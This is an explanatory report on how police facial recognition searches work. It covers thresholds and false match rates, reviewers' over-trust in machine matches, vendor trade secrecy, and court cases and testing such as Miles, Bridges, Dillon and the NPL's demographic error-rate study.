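# Proprietary Facial Recognition and Human Over-Trust in Machine Matches

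## How does a facial recognition search work, and what does a match mean?

Facial recognition is the automated comparison of faces in images, either to confirm a person's claimed identity or to identify an unknown person. Work on it began in the mid-1960s, when Woodrow Bledsoe and his colleagues at Panoramic Research had people mark facial features on photographs by hand and used a computer to compare the distances between them. Today's systems use neural networks, which are programs trained on very large numbers of examples, and their accuracy has risen steeply since about 2014. Police mostly use them to identify an unknown person from an image, such as one from a shop camera or a social media account. The software generally comes from commercial suppliers.

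Police reliance on facial recognition software raises two problems. First, vendors treat the workings of their products as trade secrets, so neither the officer who acts on a result nor the person arrested because of it can readily find out how the software produced it. Second, the people police forces count on to catch the software's mistakes may defer to it instead. These problems make each other worse, since a reviewer who does not know when a program tends to fail has little basis for deciding when to doubt it.

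Some uses of facial recognition carry more risk than others. In one-to-one verification, as at a passport gate, the software compares a face with a single stored photograph to check that the person is who they claim to be. One-to-many search compares a face with every photograph in a database, without a claimed identity to check. Police run one-to-many searches in two ways. Live scanning compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, a limited set of wanted or excluded people, and raises an alert when a face scores high enough. Retrospective search compares a stored image, after the event, with a large collection such as mugshots or driving licence photographs. Most of what follows concerns retrospective search.

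### One search in Jersey City

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026) describes a facial recognition search in a homicide investigation from start to finish. The pre-trial ruling concerned what the prosecution must tell the defence about such a search, and did not decide whether Miles was guilty. On 5 June 2021 somebody shot Ahmad McPherson dead in Jersey City. The next day an officer showed footage from a street camera about two blocks away to a confidential informant who had not seen the shooting. The informant knew one of the men in the footage as "Fat Daddy" and supplied his Instagram username. Police saved the profile photograph from that account, and the officer loaded it into a facial recognition module run by a New Jersey and New York drug-enforcement partnership. His report recorded "a positive match" for Tybear Miles.

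The officer's "positive match" described results from two commercial algorithms that disagreed, at least about the order of the candidates. In the results that prosecutors later handed over, one program returned ten candidates with Miles in eighth place, while the other returned ten with five different photographs of him in the first five places. *Brief on Behalf of Amicus Curiae* (Lerer, 2025), written for the state's public defender as an outside party to the case, identifies the programs as products of NEC and Rank One.

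The Instagram photograph was the probe image, the picture of an unknown person that goes into the search. Its quality matters more than almost anything that happens later. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, reports that the leading algorithms of 2023 returned the right person in 99.9 per cent of searches of a mugshot database of 12 million people. Those searches used standardised photographs of cooperative subjects who were in the database. When a government test used one heavily blurred probe, nearly every algorithm failed to find the right person.

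Analysts sometimes edit a probe before searching. Some edits only rotate the face to the front or correct the lighting, but others add material. *Proposed Brief of Amici Curiae*, written by Frascella, Kunkler and colleagues for two digital rights groups and an association of defence lawyers, lists techniques that the New York Police Department has used: pasting in another person's eyes, combining photographs of two different people, and drawing in a left cheek and chin that the camera had not captured. In one case an analyst got nothing useful from a poor image and instead submitted a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson, whom the suspect seemed to resemble. These examples come from advocates arguing for disclosure and do not show how common such editing is. The software processes an invented chin in the same way as a real one, and the candidate list does not indicate that the probe was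 edited.

### From photograph to number

A detector finds the face in the probe, straightens it and shrinks it, often to only 112 by 112 pixels. A feature extractor then passes those pixels through many layers of weighted sums. Each layer produces a more abstract version of the previous layer's output, and the extractor ends with a list of numbers called the template. Training sets the weights so that photographs of the same person yield similar templates despite changes in lighting, expression or age, while photographs of different people yield dissimilar ones. The individual numbers need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as the width of a nose.

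The last step compares two templates. Each can be treated as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. For templates *a* and *b*, one common measure is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which reaches 1 when they point the same way. Other algorithms measure the distance between the arrows' tips. The result, after any rescaling by the vendor, is the similarity score. In a straightforward one-to-many search, the software repeats this comparison for every photograph in the database and sorts the results. A sizable minority of products use shortcuts to avoid checking every photograph.

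In the 112-by-112-pixel image that the algorithm receives, skin pores have disappeared, and often scars and moles have too. A human examiner with the original photographs may therefore see details that the algorithm could not use. For example, a mole that is visible in one picture and missing from the other can rule a candidate out. This is the best technical reason for having a person check the result, provided the original is sharp enough to show such details.

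A score of "85 per cent" is a position on the vendor's own scale, not an 85 per cent chance that the photographs show the same person. The National Academies cite scales of 0 to 1, 0 to 100, 0 to 19,000 and 2 to 3, and no standard governs how scores should be distributed within a range. Some vendors push nearly all scores to one end or the other, while others let them spread out in a bell curve. Two strangers might hardly ever score 85 out of 100 on one product but commonly do so on another.

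A low score is ambiguous too. It may arise because the faces belong to different people, or because one of the photographs is bad.

### Thresholds and error rates

The operator of a system sets a threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. Choosing a threshold requires some knowledge of how the algorithm scores mated pairs, which are two images of the same person, and non-mated pairs, which are images of two different people. The two sets of scores overlap, so any threshold produces some errors. The false match rate is the share of non-mated pairs that score above the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers that rate but causes the system to miss more mated pairs.

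Good algorithms now make both errors rare on good images. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, report that on images representative of government use, current algorithms miss under 1 per cent of pairs showing the same person and falsely match fewer than one in a million pairs showing different people. For their own experiment, they set thresholds on four commercial algorithms using passport-style photographs of 2,091 people. A false match rate depends on the algorithm, the threshold and the images, so a threshold that gives one false match in a million on passport photographs may not do so on stills from a car park.

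One in a million is also a rate per comparison, and a search makes a great many comparisons. Suppose that police search for a man who is not in a database of 10 million photographs, each of a different person. Every comparison is then non-mated, and the expected number of false matches is

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10.

If the comparisons are independent, the chance that the search returns at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or more than 99.99 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

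| Photographs in the database | False match rate | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | about 10% |

A threshold that suits a passport gate is therefore far too loose for a national database. Live scanning uses a short watchlist but checks many more faces. A camera that compares 50,000 passers-by with a list of 1,000 people makes 50 million comparisons, and at a false match rate of one in a million it would raise about 50 false alerts.

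The average of ten false matches per search does not depend on the comparisons being independent, provided that one in a million is the right rate for these comparisons. If they were independent, about 97 of every 100 searches would return between four and seventeen false matches. But all 10 million comparisons use the same probe. An overexposed or very blurred face can score spuriously high against many strangers at once, and a distinctive face may score high against none. The average would still be ten if nine searches returned no false matches and a tenth returned a hundred.

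The false match rate also differs between groups. Most algorithms produce more false matches among women, the very young and the old, and many produce more among African, African American, East Asian and South Asian people. According to the National Academies, the rates for some algorithms differ between groups by a factor of ten, a hundred or even a thousand. Identical twins, about 0.4 per cent of US births, nearly always produce a high-scoring false match, and current algorithms cannot tell them apart. A database may also hold several photographs of one person, as the one in the Miles case evidently did, so one person who resembles the subject can fill several places on the list of matches.

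Large searches can still be useful. The highest score among strangers rises only slowly as a database grows, just as the tallest person in a crowd of 10,000 is not much taller than the tallest in a crowd of 1,000. An operator can therefore limit false matches, except those between twins, by raising the threshold modestly, but police searches commonly use no threshold.

### A list that always has names on it

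According to NPL (2025), the UK National Physical Laboratory's test of a system made by the vendor Cognitec, a retrospective search has two settings: the number of candidates to return and the threshold a photograph must pass to be included. NPL adds that no candidate should pass if the person is not in the database. This assumes a threshold that excludes poor matches, but criminal investigations usually set the threshold at zero and ask for a fixed number of candidates, such as the top 50. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), from NIST, the US standards agency that runs the main public tests of these algorithms, calls a search with a threshold of zero "investigation" and one with any higher threshold "identification".

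With the threshold at zero, the software returns 50 names whether or not the offender is in the database, because some of the 10 million photographs will always be the most similar. Every search for someone who is not in the database therefore returns at least one wrong candidate. In 2024, a Minnesota district court examined such a system and found that it produced a "cascade of inaccurate, false positives by design" (quoted in Frascella et al.).

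Investigators work like this because a low-ranked candidate can be the right person. Nearly every algorithm failed on the blurred photograph, but two did find the right man, ranking him 16th and 42nd out of 12 million. Any strict threshold would have excluded him. Bad photographs lower the scores of true matches until they are no higher than those of strangers, so the software cannot at present report that a person is absent without also missing some people who are there. For an investigator with no other lead, a list of 50 that may contain the offender is worth having. The US Department of Justice nonetheless advises police to set a minimum similarity threshold and to override it only in exigent circumstances. The disagreement is over whether it is worse to lose a lead or to put an innocent person on the list. On either view, the top entry is only the best available resemblance, and calling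 it a "match" overstates it.

Even a strict threshold would not turn a score into a probability of identity, let alone guilt. In the database of 10 million, a threshold that passes one non-mated comparison in a million would return about ten innocent people. The offender would be an eleventh if he is in the database and his photograph passes; otherwise, everyone above the threshold is innocent. An investigator who knew the exact false match rate would still need to know how likely the offender was to be in the database, which no algorithm can work out from two photographs. Rank carries some information, because with clear images a true match will usually score well above the strangers. With poor images it may not, and in the Miles search two programs ranked the same man eighth and first.

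### Why the wrong candidates look right

The software sorts millions of faces by their similarity to the probe and keeps the top few, so even the highest-ranked innocent person resembles the offender. The larger the database, the closer the best accidental resemblance is likely to be. The National Academies describe a demonstration in which testers added a photograph of a woman to 12 million unrelated faces and searched with a photograph of her sister, and every algorithm ranked the woman first. People can overrate such a likeness because they tend to judge it against their experience of ordinary strangers, among whom a close resemblance is rare.

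The likeness between the suspect and the person in the probe image therefore cannot count twice as evidence. Suppose a search picks a man out because he looks like the robber, and an officer then notes how much he looks like the robber. The officer has mostly observed the resemblance that the search selected for. Humans and machines do not use identical information, so a careful comparison can add something, especially when it finds a difference, but agreement is weaker evidence than it feels.

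A longer candidate list gives a reviewer more chances to make a mistake. If a reviewer wrongly matches photos of two different people once in a hundred times, the chance of accepting at least one wrong candidate in a list of 50 is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 per cent. This simple calculation, from the National Academies, assumes that all 50 candidates are equally hard to judge and that each decision is independent. But real reviewers see the closest lookalikes first and may stop as soon as they find one that seems to match.

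### Reviewer, investigator, witness

Police forces handle the list differently. IDEMIA (2025), a vendor, reproduces a World Economic Forum procedure in which investigators ask a separate team of face examiners to run the search. If an examiner concludes that a candidate is a possible match, two more examine the images without knowing what the first decided, and the investigators learn of a match only if all three agree. If the first examiner recognises nobody, another repeats the search from the beginning. In Jersey City, by contrast, the officer who had interviewed the informant also ran the search on the photograph and wrote up the result. The National Academies note that in practice a reviewer may have little or no training and may be under time pressure.

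Over-trust can enter at this point. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. For example, a reviewer may favour a candidate because the software ranked him first, or an investigator may discount an alibi because the software produced a name.

Displaying scores may encourage reviewers to trust a match too much. The National Academies warn that human review can be prejudiced when system operators interpret a score as "strong". The Department of Justice asks agencies to consider the risk of automation bias before they let reviewers see scores.

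After the review, the investigator is meant to treat the candidate as a lead and look for corroborating evidence that does not itself come from the search. Showing the candidate's photograph to a witness is a tempting but often poor way to get it, because the software selected that face for its likeness to the stranger the witness saw. If the software picked the wrong man, a witness who had only a few seconds' look is liable to pick him too. The case file will then show two identifications, although both rest on the same resemblance.

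The informant in the Miles case apparently already knew "Fat Daddy", and people recognise familiar faces much more reliably than they match unfamiliar ones. When police later showed the informant a mugshot of Miles, the informant confirmed that it was the same man. Miles's sister and his former girlfriend also picked him out in stills from a grocery's camera, recorded about ninety minutes before the shooting. These identifications support the name more strongly than a stranger's would have, although police gathered them after the search had pointed to Miles. They help establish who was in the neighbourhood that evening, but no witness identified Miles as the person who fired.

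## What do vendors keep secret, and from whom?

The lists that prosecutors handed over in the Miles case showed where the software had ranked him but gave no similarity scores. Scores alone would not have helped the defence much, since nobody can interpret a score without knowing how often that vendor's software scores photographs of two different people that high. Vendors generally have this information, and the law lets them keep it from competitors. The police who buy the software, the courts and the people police arrest often lack it too.

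### What the law protects

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue anyone who misappropriates it. Information qualifies if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, also of 2016, has much the same test. The information must not be generally known or easily accessible to people who normally work with information of that kind, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

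A trade secret lasts as long as it stays secret, whereas a patent is published and normally expires after 20 years. But trade secrecy gives weaker protection. A rival can legally develop the same method independently or, in general, buy the product and take it apart to learn how it works. Software licences therefore often forbid customers to reverse-engineer the product.

Facial recognition vendors rely on this protection for an ordinary commercial reason. Researchers have published many neural network designs, so much of a vendor's advantage lies in its training data and how it trains on them. Good data are expensive, and an executive from NEC's group of companies told a British court that NEC had gone to great effort and cost to gather faces from different regions of the world. A competitor who obtained the finished model could copy it in minutes and sell the same accuracy without paying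 to develop it. If that happened often, fewer companies would invest in better training, and police would end up with worse software. The training photographs also show real people, who have their own interest in keeping the images private.

Vendors also argue that disclosure would help people evade the system. This is a serious argument for withholding the model weights, which are the numbers set during training. Someone who has the weights can calculate which changes to a face, such as a pattern printed on a pair of glasses, would make its template less like that of the stored photograph or more like somebody else's. They can test thousands of patterns without alerting anyone. The argument is much weaker for other information that vendors withhold, such as the proportion of women in the training data or the false match rate, because neither helps a fugitive hide. Many vendors already submit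 their algorithms to NIST, which publishes the error rates under the vendors' names, so they evidently do not consider error rates in general too dangerous to release.

A vendor does not lose its trade secret by showing it to a customer who has promised to keep it confidential. Fear of copying is therefore a good reason to limit who sees the information and what they may do with it, but a poor reason to tell the police nothing. Courts can impose similar limits when they order disclosure. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey case about DNA software, the judges made protection of the vendor's intellectual property one factor in deciding whether a defendant could see the source code. Disler and Reilly (2025) acknowledge this in *Brief of Amicus Curiae New Jersey State Association of Chiefs of Police*, while arguing against disclosure in the Miles case.

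### What vendors can withhold

Source code is the program as engineers wrote it. Customers normally receive a compiled version that a computer can run but people cannot easily read. Most of what a neural network has learned is in its weights, not its code. The weights may be in a protected file on the customer's machines, or on the vendor's servers if police submit searches over the internet.

A vendor may also withhold the training data. It can refuse to release the photographs, or even to summarize how many there are, where they came from and which groups they show.

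Score calibration relates a score to the error rates for a given kind of image. Vendors commonly share a little of it as a recommended threshold. Most systems let police change the threshold, but without the calibration, an operator cannot tell how many more false matches a lower setting will produce. Lerer, on behalf of New Jersey's public defender, asks for both the scores in the Miles search and their scale.

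A defendant would most like to know the error rate in the customer's own configuration, meaning this version of the algorithm, with this threshold and this database, on photographs like the one police submitted. A vendor can conceal that rate only if someone has measured it. The vendor may never have seen the police force's database, and the force may never have run searches on people whose identities it already knew. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, a standards body that includes the FBI, recommends that agencies test with their own data and algorithms, but Lerer found no information on whether anyone had done so for the system in the Miles case. Some vendors that seem secretive may simply not know the error rate, and ordering them to disclose it would not help.

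The simplest way for a vendor to keep information from outsiders is never to hand it over. Public-records laws cover documents that an agency holds, so a request to a police force will not usually produce source code that only the vendor holds. Disler and Reilly, writing on behalf of the police chiefs, make the related point that an agency may not own or possess the proprietary information a defendant demands, or have an easy way to extract it.

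When a vendor does share information with the police, a confidentiality clause can forbid them to pass it on, and public-records laws commonly exempt trade secrets. The US Freedom of Information Act, which covers federal agencies, exempts both trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private in practice and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A contract clause can supply that assurance and so help keep a document from the public. Sheriffs and city police are subject to state laws, which vary. Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 also exempts trade secrets, but an authority may withhold them only if the public interest in withholding them outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

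### Bridges and the buyer's duty

South Wales Police held a licence for NEC's NeoFace Watch software and used it to scan faces live about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019. The software compared passers-by filmed by cameras on vans and poles with watchlists of 400 to 800 people, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had filmed him twice, once in a Cardiff shopping street and once outside a defence exhibition. He challenged the force's use of the technology, lost in the Divisional Court in 2019 and appealed.

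One of Bridges's grounds was the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires a public authority to consider how its policies may affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal treated this as a duty about process. Before and after adopting a policy, an authority must take reasonable steps to find out what it does not know about the policy's likely effects, and it cannot delegate this duty.

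Bridges relied on Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, who explained that an unbalanced training set can give a system a high error rate for a particular group. Jain said South Wales Police did not appear to know what data NEC had used, so the force would struggle to tell whether the software was biased. It would at least need statistics on the data, such as the numbers of men and women and of people of different races.

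The force answered with a statement from Paul Roberts, who had run NEC's facial recognition products in Britain and now worked for another NEC subsidiary. Roberts said that the precise make-up, scale and sources of the training data were commercially sensitive and that NEC could not release them. He did say that the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and covered a wide range of ethnicities from sources around the world. Jain replied that these assurances were not enough to rule out bias, and that without the data he could not say whether the software discriminated.

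The Divisional Court had found the duty satisfied. One of its two main reasons was that a human operator checked every alert and no officer would stop anyone because of an alert alone. The Court of Appeal rejected this "human failsafe" argument. The judges noted that people also make mistakes in identifying strangers, and that in any case checking each alert did not amount to an enquiry into whether the software was biased.

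The second reason was a review by a police constable, who examined 290 alerts and saw no sign of bias. The alerts were false in 124 of 188 cases for men and 84 of 102 for women, or 208 in total. The constable noted that many of the women's false alerts involved two people on the watchlist, whose generic features the software tended to match with many others. He also found that people he classed as white north European made up about 98 per cent of both the true and the false alerts.

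The judges saw that these figures left out everyone who had walked past without setting off an alert. Comparing error rates requires dividing each group's false alerts by the number of people in that group whom the cameras scanned. If the cameras had scanned 250,000 men and 250,000 women, the constable's figures would give about 50 false alerts per 100,000 men and 34 per 100,000 women. If they had scanned 400,000 men and 100,000 women, the same alerts would give 31 per 100,000 men and 84 per 100,000 women. The force could not know which was nearer the truth, because to protect privacy it deleted the data of people who did not match.

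The court therefore held that South Wales Police had not done all it reasonably could to fulfil the duty. The force had never tried to make sure, directly or through independent verification, that the software had no unacceptable racial or sex bias. The judges wrote that NEC's wish for confidentiality "may be understandable", but it did not enable the police to fulfil a duty that was theirs alone. The fact that the force was still running a trial did not excuse it either, since a trial was if anything a good time to gather the information.

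The judges had no evidence that NeoFace Watch was biased, and they declined to choose between Jain and Roberts. They also did not order NEC to reveal anything. Bridges also won on privacy and data protection grounds, and the remedy on all three grounds was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully. *Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) presents the case as being about whether the government or the person affected must test an algorithm for discrimination. On that question, the ruling helps people like Bridges a good deal, because they do not have to prove bias in a program they are not allowed to examine. A police force can ask for the information or an independent test before it signs a contract, and it can buy from another vendor if the first one refuses.

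How much information a force must obtain is less clear. The duty requires only reasonable steps, and the court did not say whether a vendor's summary of its data together with an outside test would be enough. The duty comes from a British statute, so the ruling does not bind American police.

### Florida's shared system

South Wales Police at least dealt directly with its vendor, whereas many American police forces search through another agency's system and may have no contract with the company that wrote the algorithm. One of the largest shared systems is FACES, now also known as FACESNXT, which the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida has run since 2001. IDEMIA (2025) lists the office among its Florida customers. The FACES database holds about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving licence photographs, and 221 local, state and federal agencies can search it, according to Biometric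 Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*.

Even the number of users is uncertain. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest, gives 196 or more in 2022, while the Atlas of Surveillance's *Pinellas County Sheriff's Office* entry lists more than 275. One figure may count signed agreements and the other active users.

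The plaintiff in that lawsuit is Robert Dillon, whom police arrested in 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. According to WIRED's *Wrongful Arrest Exposes Failures in One of the Oldest Police Face-Recognition Tools*, a Jacksonville Beach officer had sent neighbouring agencies phone photos of the restaurant's surveillance footage. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a search and sent back Dillon's name with a "93 percent match".

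That score passed between two agencies before it reached the investigator, and a third ran the database if the search used FACES. The officer who received it had no information about how likely a match with that score was to be correct, and the Jacksonville sergeant had not designed the scale. The vendor was best placed to explain the score but was the organisation furthest from the investigation. According to the ACLU, the Pinellas training materials leave it to the user to decide whether a candidate is a match, without giving a procedure or a numerical standard for image quality.

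It is uncertain which software produced the score of 93. WIRED reported that it was FACES, and the ACLU of Florida's original complaint, *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), said that the Jacksonville sheriff used FACES for searches. The amended complaint says more broadly that the sheriff has access to facial recognition systems "including" FACES, and it no longer names the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant. If the search used other software, IDEMIA's scale may not apply to the score.

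While still a defendant, the Pinellas office blamed "a people problem". According to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*, the office said that its results are never matches, that its agreement with the Jacksonville Beach police required training before officers used the system, and that the officer who wrongly found probable cause was liable. The office has a point, since an officer who treats a resemblance as proof makes a mistake however good the algorithm is. But training an officer to distrust a score does not teach him how far to distrust it.

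The network's agreements mostly govern how officers behave. *Arrested by an Algorithm*, an article from the local news outlet Tidings, describes a 2022 agreement between the Pinellas office and the Winter Springs police that covers training, audits, limits on use and liability, but lists no price. Police in Daytona Beach have one agreement with Pinellas for the search system and another with the state motor vehicle department for the licence photographs. Biometric Update's *Daytona Beach approves police facial recognition searches of driver's license photos* reports that the second agreement provides for quarterly reviews that record the number of users and the cases of misuse. Misuse would include looking up a neighbour, but presumably not identifying the wrong man while following every rule, so such a review could find no problems in a system that often produced false leads.

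Tidings has asked the Pinellas office under public-records law for its contracts, invoices, audits and search volumes, and has also asked how often matches turn out to be wrong. The office had not replied when the article appeared in June 2026. That may only reflect the usual delay, and the office may not have an error rate to release. Many of the records concern public money and the conduct of public employees, and a vendor's trade secrets would be a weak reason to withhold them.

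### What the police keep to themselves

Trade-secret law has little bearing on disclosing whether police ran a search. The date, the probe image, any edits to it, the operator's name and the candidate list are the police's own information. The product's name is rarely secret either. IDEMIA, for example, advertises which Florida sheriffs use its software. But in the Miles case the prosecution resisted naming the system, according to Lerer, even though the result lists it handed over showed the names of both matching engines. The New Jersey State Police wrote that it had no record of any request in the case, which left the source of those lists unclear.

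Police have their own arguments for disclosing little. Disler and Reilly compare a facial recognition search with a tip from an informant, whose identity prosecutors may often withhold, and stress that the prosecution did not plan to use the search as evidence at trial. They add that small departments may lack the resources to answer broad requests. These arguments have some force against a request for source code that a department has never seen, but much less against a request for the probe image and the name of the software, which a department could easily supply if it kept a record of each search. Unlike an informant, software also faces no risk of reprisals if police reveal its name.

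Poor record-keeping can hide a search as effectively as a refusal to disclose it. WIRED reports that when Georgetown University researchers asked the Pinellas sheriff in 2016 whether his office audited searches for misuse, he replied, "No, not really." A defendant who never learns that police searched for his face has no reason to ask the vendor for anything, and neither does a judge who isn't told about the search when deciding whether to issue a warrant. Dillon's lawyers say that the officer who applied for the warrant in his case didn't mention the poor quality of the picture used in the search.

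## Would the source code explain a match, and can testing replace it?

A vendor's source code alone would not fully explain to a defendant why the software picked his face. *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three causes of opacity. Companies and governments keep some systems secret on purpose. Few people can read code, so even a published program may be opaque to a judge. And a system that learns from data may be opaque even to its own engineers, because its many small calculations do not correspond to steps in human reasoning.

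A court order can end secrecy, and an expert can make up for a lawyer's lack of training. Lerer recounts that in *State v. Arteaga*, an earlier New Jersey case, the computer scientist Derek Riley explained why the defence needed information about the software. Neither remedy does much to make a complex learned model understandable. Burrell gives the example of a small network that reads handwritten digits. The weights in its middle layer form patterns with no obvious meaning, rather than recognisable loops and strokes. A commercial face network is typically thousands of times larger.

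### What each part of the system would reveal

The source code sets out how the software finds and crops a face, how many layers the network has and which formula compares two templates. No line of it deals with noses or eyebrows. A typical unit in the network multiplies each of its inputs *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and passes on the total if it is positive:

output = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

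The formula stays the same whatever the network has learned. If engineers load different weights, the same code will give the same two photographs a different score.

Code can still expose mistakes in the steps around the network. A program might crop faces badly, rescale scores wrongly, skip part of the database to save time or analyse the wrong face. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports false recognitions caused by a small face in the background of some photographs. The testers dealt with 28 anomalous results, including these, by marking the position of the eyes by hand where necessary and running the search again. A defence expert could find an error like that without understanding the network's weights.

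Reading the weights is useless, but an expert who has both the code and the weights can repeat a comparison, alter the probe image slightly and see whether the score changes much. A working copy of the program allows most of the same experiments without requiring the vendor to reveal the weights.

Training data would show which groups the vendor had few photographs of, which was Anil Jain's concern in the *Bridges* case. They would also show whether the vendor had trained the network on photographs later used to test it, in which case the test would overstate its accuracy. But the make-up of the data does not determine the errors. A network trained on equal numbers of men and women may still mistake one woman for another more often than one man for another, and measuring its errors is a more direct way to find out whether it does.

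For a particular arrest, the search log is probably the most useful record. A good log would hold the original probe image, any edits, the software version, the threshold, the database searched and the full candidate list with scores. It would show whether someone drew a chin into the image or lowered the threshold until a name appeared. One log cannot provide an error rate, because it does not show how the software performs on other people.

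### Covering parts of the face

Researchers have tried to explain individual scores with methods known as explainable face recognition. The simplest method is to cover part of one photograph and measure the change in the score. Suppose two photographs score 0.62. If a grey patch over the eyes lowers the score to 0.40 and a patch over the chin lowers it to 0.60, the eyes contributed more to this score. Moving the patch across the whole face produces a map of how much each region contributed. In *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (2024), Yuhang Lu, Zewei Xu and Touradj Ebrahimi instead covered faces with many random masks and calculated how strongly the visibility of each point correlated with the score. Both methods need only a working copy of the software.

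Such a map can mislead. The network may never have seen a face with a grey square on it, so the square itself may cause part of the drop in the score. Features can also be redundant. If either eyebrow alone is enough to keep the score high, covering them one at a time will suggest that neither matters. And a map that highlights the eyes does not show whether the network responded to their shape, their spacing or a shadow.

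Checking an explanation is hard because nobody knows the right answer in advance. One common test removes the regions that the map ranks highest and checks that the score falls quickly. But the map itself was often made by covering regions of the face, so the test can repeat the map's mistakes. Jonathan Williford, Brandon May and Jeffrey Byrne used a better test in *Explainable Face Recognition* (2020). They digitally replaced one region of a face, such as the nose, so that the network treated the result as a different person. A faithful explanation should then highlight that region. The methods they compared varied widely in how well they did this.

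A more worrying result comes from general image recognition. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, so it could no longer recognise anything. Some popular methods of making saliency maps still produced much the same maps. They mostly traced the edges in the picture, and a viewer would have found the maps just as convincing.

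An explanation can therefore give good grounds for doubting a match, for example if it shows that the score depends on a pair of glasses or on the background. It is much weaker as support for a match, because two strangers with very similar eyes will also produce a sensible-looking map centred on the eyes.

### Testing without looking inside

A tester can measure how often a program is wrong without explaining any single score, by giving it photographs of people whose identities are known and counting the errors. NIST has done this with commercial algorithms for many years. A developer sends a compiled version of its software, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs the developer does not get to see. NIST does not ask for source code or training data, so a vendor can take part without revealing its trade secrets.

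For one-to-many searches, NIST measures how often the software misses a person who is in the database. It also measures the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return at least one candidate above the threshold. This rate rises with the size of the database because it counts whole searches rather than single comparisons.

The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate* (February 2026) reports that the 16 algorithms at the top of NIST's table each missed fewer than 1 per cent of the people they should have found, with false positives held at 0.3 per cent. At that rate, about three in every 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database would return a false match. These figures are evidence against the claim that facial recognition in general does not work.

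A police force cannot assume that it will get the same results. It may use an older version of the product than the one NIST ranked. Its photographs may come from a doorbell camera at night, while many of NIST's come from police stations and border posts. It may set a lower match threshold or none, and its database may be much larger. A high NIST ranking is a reason to buy a product, but it does not show how often a search in Jersey City will be wrong.

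Rankings also leave out the person who checks the result. Edakoth and colleagues compared four commercial algorithms with similar accuracy and found that people accepted the hardest false matches from some nearly twice as often as from others. The main international standards for biometric testing do not cover human review, so a force that picks the algorithm with the fewest errors could pick one whose errors its reviewers are worse at catching.

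### The test of Britain's national police database

British police search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database roughly 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). They use version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* dates that version to 2020 and says Cognitec had since reached version 5.9. British police would have learned little about the version they use from a NIST score for a newer Cognitec algorithm. The Home Office instead paid the National Physical Laboratory to test the version in use, and published the results in December 2025.

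The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, film extras and police cadets). It mixed them with about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in this database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photographs it had left out. With no threshold, the software put the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches.

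The table shows the results with a threshold applied. Every column after the second gives the share of searches for people who were not in the database that still returned someone, grouped by the person in the probe image.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
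| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database was about 100 times as likely to return a false match as the same search for a white woman. Newspapers repeated that ratio, but it is imprecise because the rate for white women is based on very few errors and its standard error is as large as the rate itself. The rate for the 60 Black women in the study was 9.9 per cent, with a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate could easily be 5 or 15 per cent. The difference between the groups is still far too large to be due to chance.

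The ratio also depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.70 it falls to about five, even though nearly three-quarters of the searches for absent Black women now return a stranger. Someone comparing two products by the ratio alone could choose the worse one.

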